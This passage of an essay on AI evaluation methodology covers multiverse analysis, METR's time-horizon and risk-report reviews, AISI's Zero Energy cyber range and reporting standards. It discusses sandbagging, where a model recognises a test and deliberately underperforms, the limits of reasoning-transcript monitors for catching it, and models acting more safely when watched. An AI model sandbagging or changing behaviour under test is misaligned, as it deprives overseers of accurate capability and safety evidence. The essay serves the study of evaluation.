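However, the claim also covered future models. METR combined the measured horizon with past growth rates and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. This forecast uses the standard analysis, and METR says that most other ways of extrapolating would also stay below 20 hours. If the most generous specification raised the forecast in the same proportion as it raised the current horizon, the worst case would be about 26 hours. An analysis choice with little effect on the conclusion about the current model could therefore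 change the conclusion about the next one. Even so, a 26-hour horizon would not show that the model's successors were dangerous, because METR also expected agents to perform worse in real settings than on its tasks.

By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was just under 12 hours, with an interval that extended far beyond 20 hours. This wasn't a direct test of METR's forecast, which was for OpenAI's models, but it shows how quickly a comfortable margin can shrink.

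METR tried hard to find a better specification. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Codex and a simple scaffold that compressed its own history both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold. The comparison with Codex was imperfect because the scaffolds ran on slightly different tasks, but it suggests that a model developer's own scaffold isn't always the strongest.

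METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it had not independently verified, that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance dramatically. METR had little time as well. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and it sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

As a separate check, METR tested the model on two software projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. All five attempts at each project failed, though an earlier version of the model made three of the five. This result fits METR's expectation of less than 50% success on such tasks, but only narrowly, because five failures on a task are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

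The report also includes a "composite" agent, which gets the score of whichever agent did best on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR used it to estimate how long a horizon its tasks could measure, and warns that the figure greatly overestimates ability because the luckiest agent is chosen after the results are known. This is the same selection bias as before, repeated on every task. A developer who reported the composite as a model's best performance would exaggerate the danger, though an attacker could achieve part of the gain by trying several agents and checking each result.

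### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Some rule-out claims are based on an argument rather than a score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. It supports this with several linked claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment in all their behavior. Each claim depends on choices about which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

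Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

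A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if the method would probably have given the same result for a dangerous model. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being high-risk, and the method gives a low rating to 95% of low-risk models and 70% of high-risk ones. A low rating then reduces the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 16%. If the method gave a low rating to just 10% of high-risk models, the chance would fall to less than 3%. Evaluators can estimate how often the method misses high-risk models by testing it on models built to have the dangerous capability.

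The reviewers' reason for agreeing also makes elicitation more important. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the conclusion loses its main support when a test misses hidden capability. Even if the test was sound, the conclusion will stop holding as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could question its choices but not see what results other choices would have produced. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments.

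METR later had much wider access when it reviewed a different section, on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger.

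A claim that a figure is below a threshold needs a margin for error. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it reported a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. An estimate of 1.97 can't support a claim that the true figure is below 2 unless its error is less than 2%, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely.

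Outsiders can't settle the question by trying other reasonable analyses, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a multiverse analysis would be most useful in such cases.

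### AISI's hardest cyber range

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a possibility claim, which needed far less evidence than the two rule-out claims did. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

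| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). Counting that run as a failure would change the success rate to 92% but would not affect the claim that the model can compromise the network.

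GPT-6.2 Astra can also do it reliably: it succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts its true success rate on this network at 78% or higher with 95% confidence. The cost is low enough that many attackers could afford the setup in this specification.

The test conditions limit what the result means for real networks:

- AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards. That is appropriate for measuring capability, but the public versions would refuse many of the same requests.
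- No defenders were watching the network or responding to the attack.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
- AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The configuration mistake probably matters less than it might seem. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that the mistake alone did not make the network easy to compromise. AISI would have to correct the mistake and rerun the newer models to find out how much it helped them. For now, the claim should include the extra access as a condition.

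All the successes come from a single network. More runs on it would give a better estimate of how much results vary between runs, but they can't show how often the models would succeed on other networks. One part of OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to many real systems, so one simulation can't establish that a model meets it. The other part, about carrying out new attacks on hardened targets given a broad goal, is closer to what AISI tested. AISI says its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, which is reasonable if the simulated network counts as a hardened target.

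The security company Irregular had separately tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the third level rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge at the highest level. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because finding a serious flaw in a well-defended product is a different task from taking over a network. But anyone who had ruled out attacks on hardened networks because of the failures at the highest level would have been wrong.

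In April 2026, only one model had completed AISI's small, weakly defended network. By November, two could compromise the much harder one. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A claim that rules out a capability in this area should therefore have an expiry date, and evaluators should repeat the test when a new model or a much better scaffold appears.

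### Errors shared by every specification

A multiverse analysis can reveal an error only if some specifications have it and others don't. If every specification shares the error, their results can agree closely and all be wrong.

The most worrying example is sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Suppose an agent could solve 65% of the tasks but holds back and solves about 45% in all 12 specifications. The spread of scores will look small, the best score may be about 55% by luck, and a fresh test of that specification will bring the estimate back to about 45%. The fresh test corrects for luck but not for sandbagging, so its confidence interval may be entirely below a threshold of 60% that the agent could exceed.

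METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell when it was being tested. To look for sandbagging, METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning and found no sign of it. Only 31 came from METR's machine learning tasks. The automated reviewer for those tasks had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test. At that detection rate, finding no cases in 31 runs is compatible with sandbagging in up to about 12% of runs. The true limit could be higher, because a capable model might not mention its intention to sandbag in its reasoning. METR acknowledges that its evidence is weak.

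Anthropic's risk report also lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that knows it is being tested may act more safely than usual in a test of behavior, or try less hard in a test of capability, and either would make the result too reassuring.

Other shared errors have more ordinary causes, and they can push the result in either direction:

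| Shared condition | Likely effect on the estimate of capability |
|---|---|
| The developer knows a better technique and hasn't shared it | Too low |
| A bug weakens the version of the model being tested | Too low |
| The tasks are too short or too easy to show what the strongest models can do | Too low |
| No defenders respond during a cyber test | Too high for networks with active defenders |
| A configuration mistake gives every model extra access | Too high for attackers without that access |

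METR encountered the second of these conditions when it learned of the possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If OpenAI had not mentioned it, every scaffold and scoring rule would have used the same possibly faulty version, so comparing them would not have revealed any bug. Similarly, AISI noted in an earlier account of its ranges that they lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Averaging over several ranges would not have corrected for these omissions.

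The evaluator therefore has to vary the shared condition. For example, AISI could add defenders to a range and measure how much the success rate falls. To look for sandbagging, an evaluator can compare scores on matched tasks that differ in how much they look like a test, or train the model on a small set of similar tasks and check whether its score rises by more than such brief training could plausibly explain. Neither check is conclusive, because the model may identify even the realistic tasks as tests, and the training may fail to bring out an ability the model has. If a shared condition can't be varied, the evaluator should state it as part of the claim and widen the margin in the direction of the likely error.

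## Reporting the result and judging someone else's

A median lead of 3.5 points means little unless the reader knows which specifications produced it, which ones the evaluator dropped and how far apart the results were. A robustness report should therefore contain:

- the claim as the evaluator fixed it before the runs, and any later departure from the plan
- every choice the evaluator varied, with its options, and every choice considered but left out, with the reason
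- the number of specifications planned and the number completed
- the full range of results as well as the median, with an interval for sampling error
- rerun variation, and the number of repeats behind it
- the choices that moved the result most, and by how much
- excluded tasks, runs and specifications, and the result with them included
- the cost in tokens and money
- the logs, the code, and the exact versions of the model, scaffold and benchmark

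For a rule-out claim, the highest credible result replaces the median as the headline.

Starace's GAIA study shows why the counts matter. Starace completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs (94%), but 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were incomplete. The paper gives the main results in three versions: with crashes counted as failures, without the runs affected by the software fault, and only for questions that every combination completed at least once. It also lists its departures from the preregistration. For example, Starace planned to submit answers to GAIA's hidden test set but never did. Starace calculated the costs from token counts, and the providers' actual bills differed.

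### A model report

Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B on 100 software-repair tasks. The invented table shows A's lead in percentage points:

| Scaffold | Hidden tests, 1m tokens | Hidden tests, 4m tokens | Reviewers, 1m tokens | Reviewers, 4m tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | +2 | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| The benchmark's own | +3 | +5 | +2 | +4 |
| A's developer's | +8 | +11 | +6 | +9 |
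| B's developer's | Excluded | −3 | Excluded | −5 |

A short report could read:

> We tested the claim that model A solves more of these tasks than model B across common scaffolds. We planned 16 specifications, combining four scaffolds, two token budgets and two scoring rules, and completed 14. We excluded the two that used B's developer's scaffold at the smaller budget, because 12% of A's runs never reached the scorer. To save money, we did not vary the prompt wording. A's lead ranged from −5 to +11 points, with a median of 3.5 (95% interval −3 to +10). A led in 12 specifications, and B led in the two remaining ones that used its developer's scaffold. The scaffold had the largest influence, moving the lead by up to 14 points, compared with about 2 for the budget and about 1 for the scoring rule. Three runs of one unchanged specification gave leads of 3, 4 and 6 points. The analysis took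 2,000 runs and cost $3,700. We have released the plan, code and all logs. The data do not show which model is better overall.

The report gives both the planned and the completed number of specifications, so a reader can check whether the exclusion matters. The two missing specifications used the scaffold that suited B best. If B had led in both, A's median lead would have fallen only from 3.5 points to 3.

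The same data could also support several accurate but misleading headlines. A's developer could announce that A beats B by 11 points (p = 0.03). That is A's best result across the 14 specifications, and it comes from the scaffold made by A's developer. On the 21 tasks where the models' results differed, A won 16 and B won 5, so the p-value is correct for that specification taken alone. The developer could also say that A won 86% of specifications, without mentioning that they all used the same 100 tasks. B's developer could report a 5-point win for B and leave out the results from the other three scaffolds.

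### What published evaluations disclose

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited how research papers describe the models they test. They searched a scholarly database for papers published from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluate language models, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They used a language model to extract the details from each abstract, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers with a readable PDF. To check the extraction, two people independently coded a sample of 450 papers.

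The full texts left out most of the settings:

| Detail | Share of papers that disclose it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models with a reasoning mode | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Tool use, for models that can use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

Some papers may not mention tools because the researchers used none, but a reader can't tell. The share of papers that disclosed every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026. Half of the full-text papers are about medicine and many are not about agents, so these rates don't show how well people who evaluate agents report their work.

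The audit also found that the papers tested outdated models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the strongest one available at the time. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts described their conclusions as applying to AI in general.

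The 10.45-point gap depends heavily on the assumed delay between evaluation and publication. Most papers don't say when the evaluation took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it was 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points with no delay and falls to 3.83 with a delay of a year. Among the 746 usable papers that state a date, the median gap is 3.52 points. The gap was positive under every assumption they tried, so the evidence that papers lag behind the frontier is much stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

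Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered a specification curve with a joint test but report neither. They also continued even though the two coders' agreement on which model a paper mainly tested was 0.68, below the 0.80 their plan required. They disclose both departures, so readers can take them into account.

The closest evidence for agents is a small pilot, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026). It began when Moghadasi and Ghaderi found two scores on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart, for what was nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable. They then rated 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for disclosure of the benchmark version, scaffold, model settings, cost and types of failure.

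The eight agent papers scored 0.38 on average, ranging from 0.20 for SWE-bench and GAIA to 0.70 for AgentBench. None reported the cost of running the models or identified its container by a digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents. Some gave only a tag, which the maintainer can later attach to a different version. One person scored the papers, and several marks were close calls. For instance, SWE-bench got 0 for its scaffold, although the original paper tested models without one.

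AI companies describe their own tests in the system cards or model reports they publish with new models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and two colleagues (2025) used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, to assess three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that outside experts could help improve such tests if developers published more about them.

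Reporting was still uneven in autumn 2026. The launch tables described earlier mixed companies' own runs with copied scores, while AISI's account of Zero Energy gave the number of attempts and disclosed the configuration mistake.

### Reporting standards

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, has published official guidance for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network asks evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code version, prompts and scoring settings. It also asks them to run several trials per question, report uncertainty, and record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, and how each change affected the results. An evaluator who did this would already have many of the results needed for a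 multiverse analysis.

The guidance formally excludes agent evaluations, although it says many of its practices apply to them. It also recommends tuning prompts and settings on 70–80% of the questions and reporting the score on the rest. This prevents tuning from inflating the final score, but it can leave very few tasks for calculating that score. If 25 of 100 tasks are kept for the final score, its standard error can be as high as 10 percentage points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

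In January 2026, NIST, the US federal standards agency, announced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers agent systems as well as language models, and one of its three parts is about analysing and reporting results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a second publication, which warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can hide assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance or misstate the uncertainty.

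Researchers have proposed shorter checklists. VERSIO-AI, by Gringras and Salahshoor, has 13 items, including the scaffold, tool use and the number of runs per question. They consider three items essential: the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, and whether the paper claims to describe the frontier or something narrower. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's five-part form adds cost and a count of each type of failure.

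Both checklists cover the configuration behind a published score but not the results that other configurations would have produced, so a developer could complete every item and still publish only its most favourable result. The network's record of discarded settings would reveal this if the evaluator published it.

### Cost and secrecy

Running many specifications is expensive, and the network leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should put first. Fractional designs reduce the number of runs, and the evaluator can test new analysis choices on saved logs at almost no cost. If the evaluator releases the logs, other people can do those analyses at their own expense.

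Describing a specification takes far less effort than running one. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting their three essential items takes about two sentences. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines that make two open-source agent programs save a file of settings at the end of each run. A small budget is therefore a good reason to test only one or two specifications, but it doesn't justify leaving out the details of those tests.

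Deciding what to keep secret is harder. The logs of a successful cyberattack or a biological weapons test could help someone repeat it, and published tasks may end up in the training data of later models. In the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the network's Canadian member proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can explain how experts wrote and checked them, and perhaps add harmless made-up examples.

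A public summary of a dangerous-capability test can usually still include the number of specifications, the range of results, the rerun variation and the exclusions. The riskiest detail to publish is the choice that raised the score most, because an attacker could learn from it what to try. The evaluator could state publicly that one change of scaffold added 20 points, and name the scaffold only in the full report to a government institute. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret plan before the runs, so that a trusted reviewer can later confirm that nobody changed the plan.

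These remedies still require the public to trust the reviewer, who may see only what the company chooses to share. The summary should therefore name the reviewer and state what access they had and whether the company could block publication. According to the Canadian post, evaluators should also disclose any relationship with the developer.

### Questions for a reader who has only the score

Without the logs, a reader can't rerun the analysis, but the answers to a few questions show how much the score can support:

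| Question | What the answer permits |
|---|---|
| Which model version, scaffold, tools and budget produced the score? | With a full answer, the score describes that system. Without one, it shows at most that some unknown configuration reached it. |
| How many tasks were there, and how many attempts at each? | The reader can estimate the standard error. If the numbers are missing, a lead of a few points is not evidence that one model is better. |
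| How many configurations did the evaluator try? | If the evaluator fixed one in advance, the score is a fair estimate for it. The best of several is probably too high, but can still show that the model is capable of the tasks. |
| Did the same evaluator run both models under the same conditions? | If so, the scores can support a comparison under those conditions. If not, only a very large gap means much. |
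| What happened to crashed, excluded and cheating runs? | If the counts are available, the reader can treat all these runs as failures and see whether the conclusion survives. |
| Has anyone found the same result with another good scaffold? | If so, the claim may be about the model. If not, it should name the scaffold. |
| For a claim that a model can't do something, how hard did the evaluator try? | Strong scaffolds, large budgets and a wide margin can support the claim for now. Failure in one basic scaffold shows only that this system failed. |

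Meta reported, for example, that Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4% on DeepSWE using mini-SWE-agent at the highest reasoning setting. If it attempted each of the 113 tasks once, the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 83%. A reader can conclude that this system solves roughly three-quarters of such tasks, or somewhat fewer if Meta tried several configurations and reported the best. The reader can't conclude that Muse Spark is better than its rivals, because Meta took their scores from a leaderboard.
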